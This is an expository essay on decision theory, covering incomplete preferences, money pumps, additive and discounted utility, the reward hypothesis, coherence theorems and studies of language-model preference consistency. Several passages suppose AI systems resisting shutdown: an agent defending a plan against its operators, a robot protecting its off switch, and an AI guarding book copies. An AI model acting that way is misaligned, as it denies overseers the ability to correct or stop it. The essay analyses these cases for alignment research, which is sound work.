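An agent can choose between two options even if its preferences are incomplete. When it has no preference, it may just pick one, and we can't tell from that choice whether it was indifferent. Thornley tests for indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Now suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. She has a preferential gap between them, which means that she has no preference but isn't indifferent, since any small improvement would turn indifference into a preference.

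The test can wrongly indicate incompleteness. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two, and likes the difference. He is indifferent between a cup with one lump and a cup with two. If we improve the first cup by giving it three lumps, he is still indifferent between the cups. His preferences are complete, but his indifference isn't transitive. Inferring incompleteness from the test therefore requires further rationality conditions, and *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out which ones.

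Completeness also doesn't require an agent to have thought about every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, and an agent can have this disposition towards pairs it has never considered, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without having stored all the sums.

### A loss that nothing forces

Suppose the collector has the egg. A trader will offer her the album in exchange for it, and if she accepts, he will offer to give the egg back for the album and $1. She has no preference against either exchange. If she makes both, she has paid $1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

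The collector compares complete outcomes at each step, so the pump doesn't assume value additivity. But while the professor with cyclic preferences paid because he preferred paying to what would otherwise follow, the collector can refuse either exchange without going against any preference. Gustafsson, who takes this pump from the philosopher Ruth Chang, calls it non-forcing. He admits it is a poor scheme for the trader, who may end up having only swapped an album for an egg.

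Thornley proposes that an agent use this freedom by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The collector turned down the egg when she took the album, so she keeps the album rather than take the egg with $1 deducted.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy conflicts with its preferences only if the agent likes B less than A, and so must take C, but likes C less than B. By transitivity, it then likes C less than A too. Since both remaining options are worse than A, the agent would have taken A at the start.

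This proof depends on transitivity. If the agent had no preference between A and C, it could turn down A planning to take C later, and the policy would then make it take C even though it prefers B to C.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes the idea under a weaker condition, which excludes only cycles of weak preference that contain at least one strict preference. An agent following Petersen's rule compares whole plans. From the acceptable plans still open to it, the agent picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the case just described, it rejects B because A is better and C because B is better, so it takes A and the conflict never arises.

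Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. If the agent plans ahead without predicting its own later choices, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent uses backward induction, the result holds without this restriction. However, the result is not guaranteed under backward induction if the agent's choice rule ignores the past, because the agent then compares only the options still available.

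Under both proposals, what an agent should do depends on its history. Suppose two collectors have the same preferences, and each can exchange an album she owns, plus $1, for an egg. The first gave up the same egg to get her album, and the second inherited hers. Thornley's policy forbids the exchange for the first collector but permits it for the second. Yet both can reach the same outcomes from here, so decision-tree separability requires the exchange to be rational for both or for neither.

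### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson made this objection in a forum reply to Thornley. He doesn't doubt that agents can remember what they turned down, but once the collector has the album, she can no longer have the egg for free, so he sees no reason for her to refuse the egg with $1 deducted. In his book, he calls the missed opportunity a sunk cost.

Gustafsson holds that making both exchanges is irrational. He argues that if the agent's preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. By separability, the second exchange isn't irrational, so the first must be. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so it was irrational to give up the egg even if she goes on to keep the album.

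Gustafsson generalizes this into a principle of precaution. An agent should not go on if doing so might leave it with something worse than it can have now, and could not leave it with anything better. A collector who follows this principle keeps the egg and avoids the simple pump. Gustafsson then exploits her caution. She has the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

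1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg and $1 for the album.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. At the fourth offer, she has a gap between the egg and the album with $1 deducted, so she might accept. Refusing the third offer might therefore get her the album with $1 deducted, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she is then choosing between the album and the egg with $2 deducted. She has a gap there too, so she might pay the $2. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg with $1 deducted, so she pays $1 at the start. If her gaps persist despite small changes in her wealth, a trader can design a longer series of offers that costs her a large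 sum.

Five of this pump's ten premises, including decision-tree separability, also support the pump against cycles. Three more yield the principle of precaution, as just described. The other two concern gaps. The first is that a gap remains after some small loss on one side, which Gustafsson treats as part of the definition of a gap. The second is that if it does, it also remains after some small loss on the other side.

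A collector who follows Thornley's policy avoids this loss. She has refused to pay $1 for the egg, so she won't pay $2 for it. If she refuses the album, she won't later take it on worse terms. She ends up with either the egg or the album, and she keeps all her money.

### What each side has to accept

Suppose the collector always settles gaps by keeping what she has, and is certain that she would keep the album. Gustafsson still has to say that it would be irrational for her to exchange the egg for the album, although the exchange would be fine if the trader had no second offer. He grants that this may seem puzzling, but replies that he assumes nothing in his argument about what she expects to do. That is correct, but it is hard to see how an offer she is certain to refuse could make an otherwise acceptable exchange irrational. One could explain her confidence by saying that it would be irrational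 to break her own rule for settling gaps, but Gustafsson points out that this denies separability.

Thornley has to accept that two agents with the same preferences and options may have to choose differently because of their pasts. This is a milder departure from separability than an agent with Allais preferences needs. A resolute agent may have to keep to its plan when it would prefer to gamble, while the collector's history matters only when she chooses between options she doesn't rank. The last section set aside the view that an agent may keep to a plan only if it doesn't prefer to abandon it, because that view didn't help an agent with a strict preference for abandoning its plan. The view is enough for the collector because she has no such preference.

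Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. For predicting that, it matters more that the policy works than that it is rational by Gustafsson's standard. A collector who follows it loses nothing, so the threat of money pumps gives neither her nor the designer of a similar AI system a reason to fill in the missing preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites both Thornley and Petersen in arguing that designers can build systems with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents.

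### Many sums instead of one

Giving up completeness doesn't mean giving up additivity across states. Suppose the collector has two utility functions:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 100 | 60 |
| Album | 60 | 100 |
| Each dollar | 1 | 1 |

The agent ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when both utility functions do. The first function assigns 100 to the egg and 60 to the album, and the second assigns 60 to the egg and 100 to the album, so she ranks neither at least as high as the other. Adding $1 to the egg raises its values to 101 and 61, which doesn't change either function's ranking, so the gap remains. She prefers the egg only when at least $40 is added to it.

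Now let her choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bonus | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 | 81 | 81 |
| Without bonus | Album | Egg | 80 | 80 |

The bet with the bonus has a higher value on both functions, so she prefers it. But on heads she doesn't prefer its outcome to the other bet's, and the same is true on tails. Her preference appears only when each function adds up its terms over the two states.

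Some philosophers think she need not prefer the bet with the bonus, because whatever happens, the other bet won't give her anything she likes less than what this one would have given. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) disagrees, arguing that she must prefer the bet that offers the same chances of better outcomes. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a related conflict, involving lotteries over two people's lives, to argue for completeness without a money pump.

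Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that any preferences over lotteries that are transitive and satisfy VNM independence and a continuity condition can be represented by a set of utility functions, as the collector's are. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. Robert Aumann had shown in 1962 that, under similar conditions, a single utility function can agree with all of an agent's strict preferences. The average of the collector's two functions does this. But it scores the egg and the album at 80 each, so it ranks the egg with $1 above the album, a preference she doesn't have.

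The collector satisfies the sure-thing principle because each of her functions is a sum over states, but she has no single sum that settles every comparison.

Preference gaps can also come from beliefs. In the urn example, the chance of red lay between 30% and 70%. An agent might prefer one bet to another only if the first is better at every chance in that range. This agent has a gap between a $100 bet on heads, which is worth $50 whatever the chance of red, and a $100 bet on red, which is worth anything from $30 to $70. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump assumes a weak order, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

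Incompleteness makes it harder to obtain a common utility function, one that is the same in every state, when the probabilities must be derived from the preferences. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for acts and obtains a set of sums over states, in which the utility function may differ from state to state. At least one of the sums must consist of probabilities and a common utility function, but the others need not. These models also assume transitivity, which people with incomplete preferences may violate. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incompleteness and intransitivity together in its data, and notes that nobody has yet built a model of both based on the independence axiom.

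### Choosing when the sums disagree

An agent with gaps still has to act, and its actions may fit a single sum even if its preferences don't. Suppose the collector chooses twice and keeps both prizes. First she can have an egg with $1 or her own album. Then she can have another egg, or her parents' album with $1. The second egg and album matter to her as much as the first, and both functions add the values of the prizes:

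| First choice | Second choice | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg and $1 | Egg | 201 | 121 |
| Egg and $1 | Album and $1 | 162 | 162 |
| Album | Album and $1 | 121 | 201 |
| Album | Egg | 160 | 160 |

If she settles each choice arbitrarily, she may end up in the last row, with one egg and one album, when she could have had one of each plus $2. Thornley's policy rules this out. But each of the other three rows is best under some weighting of the two functions (the first alone, an equal mixture, or the second alone), so whichever she picks, an observer could describe her as maximizing a single sum.

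A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raised a worry of this kind, that the agent settles on a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that picking a plan does not reveal a preference for it. An agent that can have an egg, an egg with $1 or an album may take the album now, and take the egg with $1 when it next faces the same options. The commenter seems right about behaviour within one plan, and Petersen seems right about what we can predict before the agent has picked one. Petersen also proves that, in some cases where the agent doesn't know what options will turn up, repeated choice can complete its preferences only up to a limit that depends on how many options are mutually incomparable.

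The dispute matters because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would have no reason to give anything up to change the time. The commenter feared that such an agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agreed that gaps alone would not prevent this, and said Thornley's proposal also restricts how the agent chooses.

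## Does a goal-directed agent need utility that adds up over time?

The collector's choices may fit a single utility function even though her preferences do not. So does any other behaviour, if the utility function can depend on everything that happens. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Imagine a full list of what an agent would do after every possible history. At each step, the agent gets 1 unit of utility if it does what the list says and 0 if it does anything else. Nothing else it could do would score higher, so it maximizes its total utility. (If some actions would end the history early, the agent might gain by deviating once to keep going, so the recipe must then also give it nothing after a deviation.)

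This is the triviality objection to coherence arguments. By this construction, a robot that only twitches is maximizing utility, and so is an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A. Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, and Shah sees no particular way to exploit either. So even if coherence arguments showed that a superintelligent AI would maximize some utility function, we couldn't infer that it would plan, gather resources or resist shutdown. Shah thinks people may well build AI systems that pursue goals, but because of what people want from such systems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but says he misses a connection between the axioms and goals.

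In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) traces the problem to what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, he has paid $150 to end up where he began. If they are complete histories, he may simply like round trips, and no series of choices could show him to be incoherent. But defining outcomes as momentary states excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world in any one year doesn't determine whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or false.

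Utility that adds up over time counts every moment and gives each its own value, but this rules nothing out if that value can depend on the whole past. Shah's recipe already adds up utility over time. We therefore also have to limit what each moment's value can depend on.

### One function, many periods

In economics, the usual limit is that each term depends only on what the agent consumes in that period. If it consumes x₁ in the first period, x₂ in the second and so on, the discounted utility of the sequence is

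u(x₁) + ρ·u(x₂) + ρ²·u(x₃) + …

where the discount factor ρ lies between 0 and 1. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave a set of conditions for this formula. His analysis had some technical problems, such as forcing utility to be bounded without his intending it. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired it, and state the two main conditions in this form:

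1. Initial-tradeoff independence: if two sequences differ only in the first two periods, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what they have in common later.
2. Stationarity: if two sequences begin with the same consumption, dropping it and moving everything else forward by one period doesn't change the preference between them.

Under the first condition, trade-offs between periods 1 and 2 don't depend on consumption in other periods. By stationarity, the same is true of periods 2 and 3, periods 3 and 4, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, coordinate independence holds for all periods, and with continuity a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … represents the preferences. Stationarity also means that putting the same consumption in front of every sequence doesn't change the ranking, so V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … represents it too. Additive representations are unique up to a common positive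 scale factor and added constants, so each function must be the one before it times the same factor ρ, plus a constant.

Such simple postulates can imply impatience because an endless run of equally good days must have a finite value, which requires a discount factor below 1. The full theorem also assumes that preferences form a weak order and that the first period matters, and it has two conditions that keep the very distant future from dominating. In *Time discounting under uncertainty*, Bastianello and Faro (2019) work in Savage's framework and use a strong form of stationarity to characterize discounted expected utility, which sums over states and periods.

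Someone who enjoys wine, but not two days in a row, violates stationarity. She prefers a week that starts with wine to a week without any, but adding a day with wine before both weeks reverses her preference. Her preferences, like the shoe dealer's, need not expose her to a money pump.

A weaker condition, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists as non-complementarity, requires only that the agent's ranking of today's consumption not depend on the future, and that its ranking of futures not depend on today. This condition splits a sequence into two components, today and the rest, and coordinate independence with only two components does not guarantee that utility is a sum. The agent may instead have recursive utility, which combines today's consumption with the value of the rest in some way other than addition. According to Becker and Boyd, who survey such models, additive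 utility dominated research in economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, and economists set aside the question of whether it was plausible.

Violating stationarity does not by itself make an agent exploitable. Suppose that on Monday an agent gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 to utility on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. It prefers 15 units on Wednesday (weighted value 6) to 10 on Tuesday (5), but it prefers 10 on Monday (10) to 15 on Tuesday (7.5). If it resets the weights each morning, so that the current day always gets a weight of 1, then on Tuesday it will take the 10 units instead of waiting for the 15, and on Monday it would pay to prevent this. If it keeps Monday's weights for the rest of the week, it waits as planned without paying anyone. Avoiding the loss requires the agent to stick to its plans, which it can do without discounting at a constant rate.

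### From utility to reward

The same sum appears in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from numerical rewards. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, action and next state. The system tries to maximize the expected total reward over time, often giving later rewards less weight. Computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximizing such a total.

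Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which preferences this covers. They take outcomes to be finite histories, made up of transitions that each consist of an observation and an action. If an agent's preferences over lotteries on these histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it has a utility function u over histories. We can then define the reward for a transition t, after a history h, as the utility it adds:

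r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If the empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. The four axioms are therefore enough to write every such goal as a sum of rewards. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the sum is only another way of writing u.

For a reward that depends on the latest transition alone, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It says that each transition t has a number γ, from 0 to 1, such that for any A and B the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

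- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A

When γ is 1, both are even chances, and the axiom requires that the agent not care whether t comes before the history it likes more or the one it likes less. This has the form of Fishburn's additive independence, with "t or nothing" as one part of the outcome and "A or B" as the other. For other values of γ, under the axiom, putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ.

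Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility function, a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

and the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. To derive the formula, let r(t) be the utility of t alone, and apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ gives the equation. The discount can differ between transitions, and a discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formal version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

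The fifth axiom is closely related to stationarity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a memoryless condition, under which an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers t followed by A to t followed by B. Given the other four axioms, this condition is equivalent to the fifth axiom if γ can be any positive number. Koopmans also needed a condition on trade-offs because his sequences involved no lotteries. Here, putting t in front of every history leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, and two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. The change in zero point is r(t), and the change in unit is γ(t).

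No exploitation argument in the earlier sections supports this fifth axiom. The wine drinker can violate it and still satisfy the first four axioms by ranking lotteries by the expected utility of whole sequences, which also protects her from money pumps.

Some goals already conflict with the first four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages also conflict with these axioms. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as it can while using at most 10 units of energy on average. A route that delivers 3 parcels with 10 units is better than one that delivers 5 with 14, because the second exceeds the limit. If each route is instead combined with a 50% chance of staying in the depot, average energy use falls to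 5 and 7 units. Both options are then within the limit, so the one with the 5-parcel route is better. This reversal violates VNM independence.

### A robot and two rooms

A cleaning robot makes two trips from a hall, each to room A or room B. Its goal is to visit both rooms exactly once. Suppose its state is just its location, and let a and b be the rewards for a trip to A and a trip to B.

| Trips | Total with location only | Total with memory |
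|---|---|---|
| A, then B | a + b | 2 |
| B, then A | a + b | 2 |
| A twice | 2a | 1 |
| B twice | 2b | 1 |

For the first two rows to beat the others, b must be greater than a and a must be greater than b. Discounting doesn't help, because the robot should prefer whichever place it hasn't visited for its second trip, but a reward based on location ranks the second trips the same way wherever it went first. If a and b are equal, all four rows tie.

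In the last column, the state also includes the last room the robot visited. The robot gets 1 for entering a different room and 0 for entering the same room again. This reward is Markov because the state now includes everything the reward depends on.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a similar result for an agent with two states and two actions that should use each action in exactly one state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions) optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states. Bowling and colleagues find that this task violates their fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues also describe tasks where the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude these tasks earlier, because their setup allows no preference between two policies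 that produce the same histories.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, characterize the sets of policies that a Markov reward can make optimal. For each such set, there must be a list of permitted actions for each state such that the optimal policies are exactly those that use only permitted actions. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition because a policy could use only permitted actions and still go in different directions in different states. Markov rewards also can't make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which keep a memory of what has happened, can express an ordering of this two-state kind that Markov rewards can't.

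So a Markov reward rules out some goals, but much less behaviour. If an agent's action depends only on its state and involves no chance, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that we can make its behaviour optimal by giving it a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other. This is nearly Shah's recipe. The reward is informative about behaviour only when the agent acts differently in the same state. For example, a robot that leaves the hall for A and later leaves it for B can't be following a reward over location that favours either trip.

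Each item of memory added to the robot's state lets Markov rewards express more goals, but it weakens even this test because those rewards also fit more behaviour. If the state contains the whole history, the robot is never in the same state twice, so some Markov reward fits any deterministic behaviour. Over ten trips, a reward that depends only on location has two adjustable values, while a reward that depends on history can give each of the 1,024 possible sequences its own total.

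We can't simply leave memory out of an agent's state, though. Ngo notes that an agent that leaves a good place, learns something useful elsewhere and comes back would then seem to have gone in a circle for nothing. The traveller in his example doesn't really return to the same state either, because he is a little older and remembers the journey.

### Value only at the end

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) proves a nontrivial result without assuming that utility adds up over time. The agent moves through a deterministic world for a fixed number of steps. At each step it sees the whole state and can choose its action based on the state and the time. It cares only about the final state and gets no reward along the way.

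Provably, some policies are optimal only if the agent values all final states equally, in which case every policy is optimal. These are the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together. For example, an agent that could go anywhere but always stays where it is can't be optimizing the final state, because staying would be optimal in every state only if no state were better than any other.

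The proof works backward from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state reachable from it. In an example from the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a building has a front door and a side door, and both lead to prize rooms A and B. Suppose the agent chooses room A from the front door but room B from the side door at the same time step. If both choices are optimal, each room is at least as good as the other, so they are equally good. If other choices show that B and C are equally good, and that C and D are too, then all four rooms are equally good. If a chain like this includes every final state, the agent values all final states equally and has no goal to pursue.

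The theorem needs no trader, payments or lotteries. Wentworth and Lorell expect it to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal, but the proof fails when the agent can't observe the whole state. The proof also assumes that the agent assigns values to final states, and one commenter objected that a coherence theorem ought to derive such values from preferences. The reply was that the theorem describes what it takes for a system to steer some distant part of the world. On this reading, the theorem shows what an agent's choices must look like if it pursues long-range goals well, but doesn't predict that it will have such goals.

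Defining utility as a sum of rewards over time would weaken the result. If we could choose the rewards at every earlier step, we could reward each action so heavily that nothing later mattered, and any policy would be optimal for some rewards. Wentworth and Lorell can allow occasional rewards at earlier steps, provided there are long stretches without any. The theorem constrains the agent's behavior during those stretches, because its choices there matter only for what they lead to later.

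The result also depends on different routes leading to the same state. If the final state records which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes. An agent that gets a bonus for walking straight ahead can then choose A from one door and B from the other without inconsistency. Similarly, if the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes meet, any path it takes is an optimal way to reach its endpoint.

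### Which assumption makes a goal?

One reason to require additivity is that it lets us use what we learn about an agent to predict its behaviour in new situations. If a trip to room A is worth the same whatever came before, we can estimate its value in one building and use that estimate in another. Additive utility can also give an agent a lasting reason to keep running, since each further day may bring more reward. In reinforcement learning, designers already write goals as sums of rewards.

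But we can't distinguish a goal from a habit just by checking that utility adds up over time. Suppose the twitching robot has an off switch, and that it could stop twitching for one step to keep someone from pressing it. If the robot gets 1 unit of utility for each twitch and nothing after shutdown, protecting the switch is optimal whenever this allows more than one extra twitch. The actual robot just goes on twitching, which is optimal if it also gets 1 unit for every step it spends switched off. Both utility functions add up over time, but only the first gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown.

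An author who wants her book to be read every year has a goal whose utility does not add up over the years. A reader in year 500 is worth nothing to her if nobody read the book in year 400, so the value of one year depends on the others. An AI system with this goal would still have reasons to plan for centuries, protect copies of the book and avoid being switched off too early. The goal can be written as a utility function over the final state if that state includes one bit recording whether any year has passed without a reader.

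Goal-directedness therefore doesn't need additivity over time. A utility function over a restricted set of features is closer to what it needs, but somebody has to choose the features. Wentworth and Lorell want to restrict them only to things far away in time or space, which doesn't require a list of resources the agent wants. A commenter replied that everything an agent does leaves traces in the distant future, so a preference about present actions could be described as a preference about those traces. Another commenter agreed that in principle a preference for never lying could be restated as an absurdly complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. In practice, he thought, many routes lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure, and an agent that cared only about the contents of a ledger in 2050 could do as it liked for years and then alter the ledger.

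This answer works if we group together final states that differ only in molecular details. Ngo anticipates this, arguing that no coherence condition requires an agent to group outcomes as people would. He concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour. That seems too strong, because if we know which features a system cares about, we can use Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to identify which choices would be inconsistent with pursuing them. But we have to learn those features from something other than coherence, such as the system's training.

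## Which of these conditions do AI systems violate?

Most evidence about the preferences of AI systems comes from language models, because researchers can easily ask a model to choose between two options thousands of times. Much of this evidence concerns completeness and transitivity. Less of it concerns independence, and almost none concerns whether the value of an option is the sum of the values of its parts.

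A language model draws each answer from a probability distribution, so it may choose A over B seven times out of ten. As *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, such variation doesn't by itself make a chooser irrational. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, but picks the higher-ranked of any two options only with probability p. If we ask about each pair once, the three answers form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 that is 24%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. So a high rate of cycles may only mean that the model's choices are noisy. To show that its preferences are intransitive, a tester needs to repeat the questions and find a pattern that noise around a single ranking can't produce.

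### One number per outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put most questions ten times, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any liking for one letter. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ, so that

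P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals ½ at zero. The fitted utilities predicted choices that had played no part in the fit, and did so better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. If p is the same for every pair, that takes a p of about 0.99, so these models must have been both decisive and well ordered. The higher rates in small models tell us less, since indecision could account for them.

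The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but utilities also fit the choices of newer ones well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes from four domains. The utilities predict 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do. Mazeika and colleagues had also compared utilities with behavior, using open questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

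A good fit shows that one number per outcome predicts the model's choices. For a finite list of outcomes, this amounts to a weak order plus noise. The fit doesn't depend on what an outcome consists of, so an agent that wants shoes only in pairs would fit just as well as one that adds up the values of single shoes.

Two other studies also found that models' choices were mostly transitive. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 choice experiments designed for humans, and compared the answers with two statistical models of a transitive chooser. The Llama models generally satisfied transitivity, and the violations occurred only in versions tuned for chat or instructions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models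 choose between assets described by expected return and standard deviation. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive.

### Cycles that noise doesn't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) report less reassuring results in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each of these four tasks had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders and under four wordings, with repeated samples.

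Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, it should choose i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Any single ranking satisfies this condition if every item is subject to the same independent noise. They measured how far models fell short of the condition on average and compared this with the shortfall such a ranking would produce by chance. The models' shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and it remained significant when the wording and order were held fixed.

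They count the model of Mazeika and colleagues among those that this test rules out. That seems wrong, because that model lets the noise differ between outcomes. If k's utility is very noisy, k will win nearly half its comparisons even against i, which always beats j. Unequal noise can't produce a cycle of majority choices, since x beats y more than half the time exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y). But Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

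One proposed explanation for cyclic choices is that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. If it ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest, it chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Such a mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. The explanation doesn't cover every case, since in eight of the 28 combinations the best mixture had only one component.

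Whether a trader can exploit the model depends on how long it keeps a ranking. If it draws a new ranking at each offer, a trader can lead it round the cycle, charging a fee for every exchange it accepts. If it keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, the trader can't do this within that conversation. Chawla and colleagues used separate prompts, so their results don't show which of these happens.

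### Improving one option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge Mazeika and colleagues. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to A, it should prefer the improved A to B. So the rate at which the model chooses a version over a given statement should never fall as the version improves.

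Across 16 model configurations, the share of seven-step curves that passed averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Coherence didn't increase steadily with model size. Without step-by-step reasoning, 25.3% of curves passed for GPT-5.4-Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

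These figures overstate the amount of intransitivity. A curve fails if the win rate dips from 90% to 85%, even though the model still prefers both versions to the statement. A cycle requires the rate to fall from above half to below half. The measure also favours decisive models, because a curve that stays at 100% passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat curves. GLM-4.5 Base, a base model, had the lowest score. Its choices followed the improvements more reliably than most models' choices did, but its finely graded probabilities gave its curves more chances to dip. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1, so many failures are probably real reversals, but the headline figure doesn't separate these from small dips.

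### Is anyone testing for gaps?

Completeness is harder to test than these studies suggest. Mazeika and colleagues measure it by how decisively a model chooses, and Buchanan and Foster by the probability that its answer is one of the options offered. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) counts a violation when a model says it is undecided or changes its choice after the options are reordered. None of these measures can identify a preferential gap, because the collector choosing between the egg and the album would name one if she had to, and might always name the same one.

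Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model has no clear preference, it often answers "A" (or "B") whichever outcome has that label. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because the utility model fits better if they treat such pairs as ties. But a model with a gap in its preferences might do the same. Adding a dollar to one option could distinguish indifference from a gap, since only a model with a gap would still answer "A" in both orders. The ladders of Ajayi and colleagues come close to this test, but they count a curve that stays flat at 50% as coherent.

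### The same choice in other words

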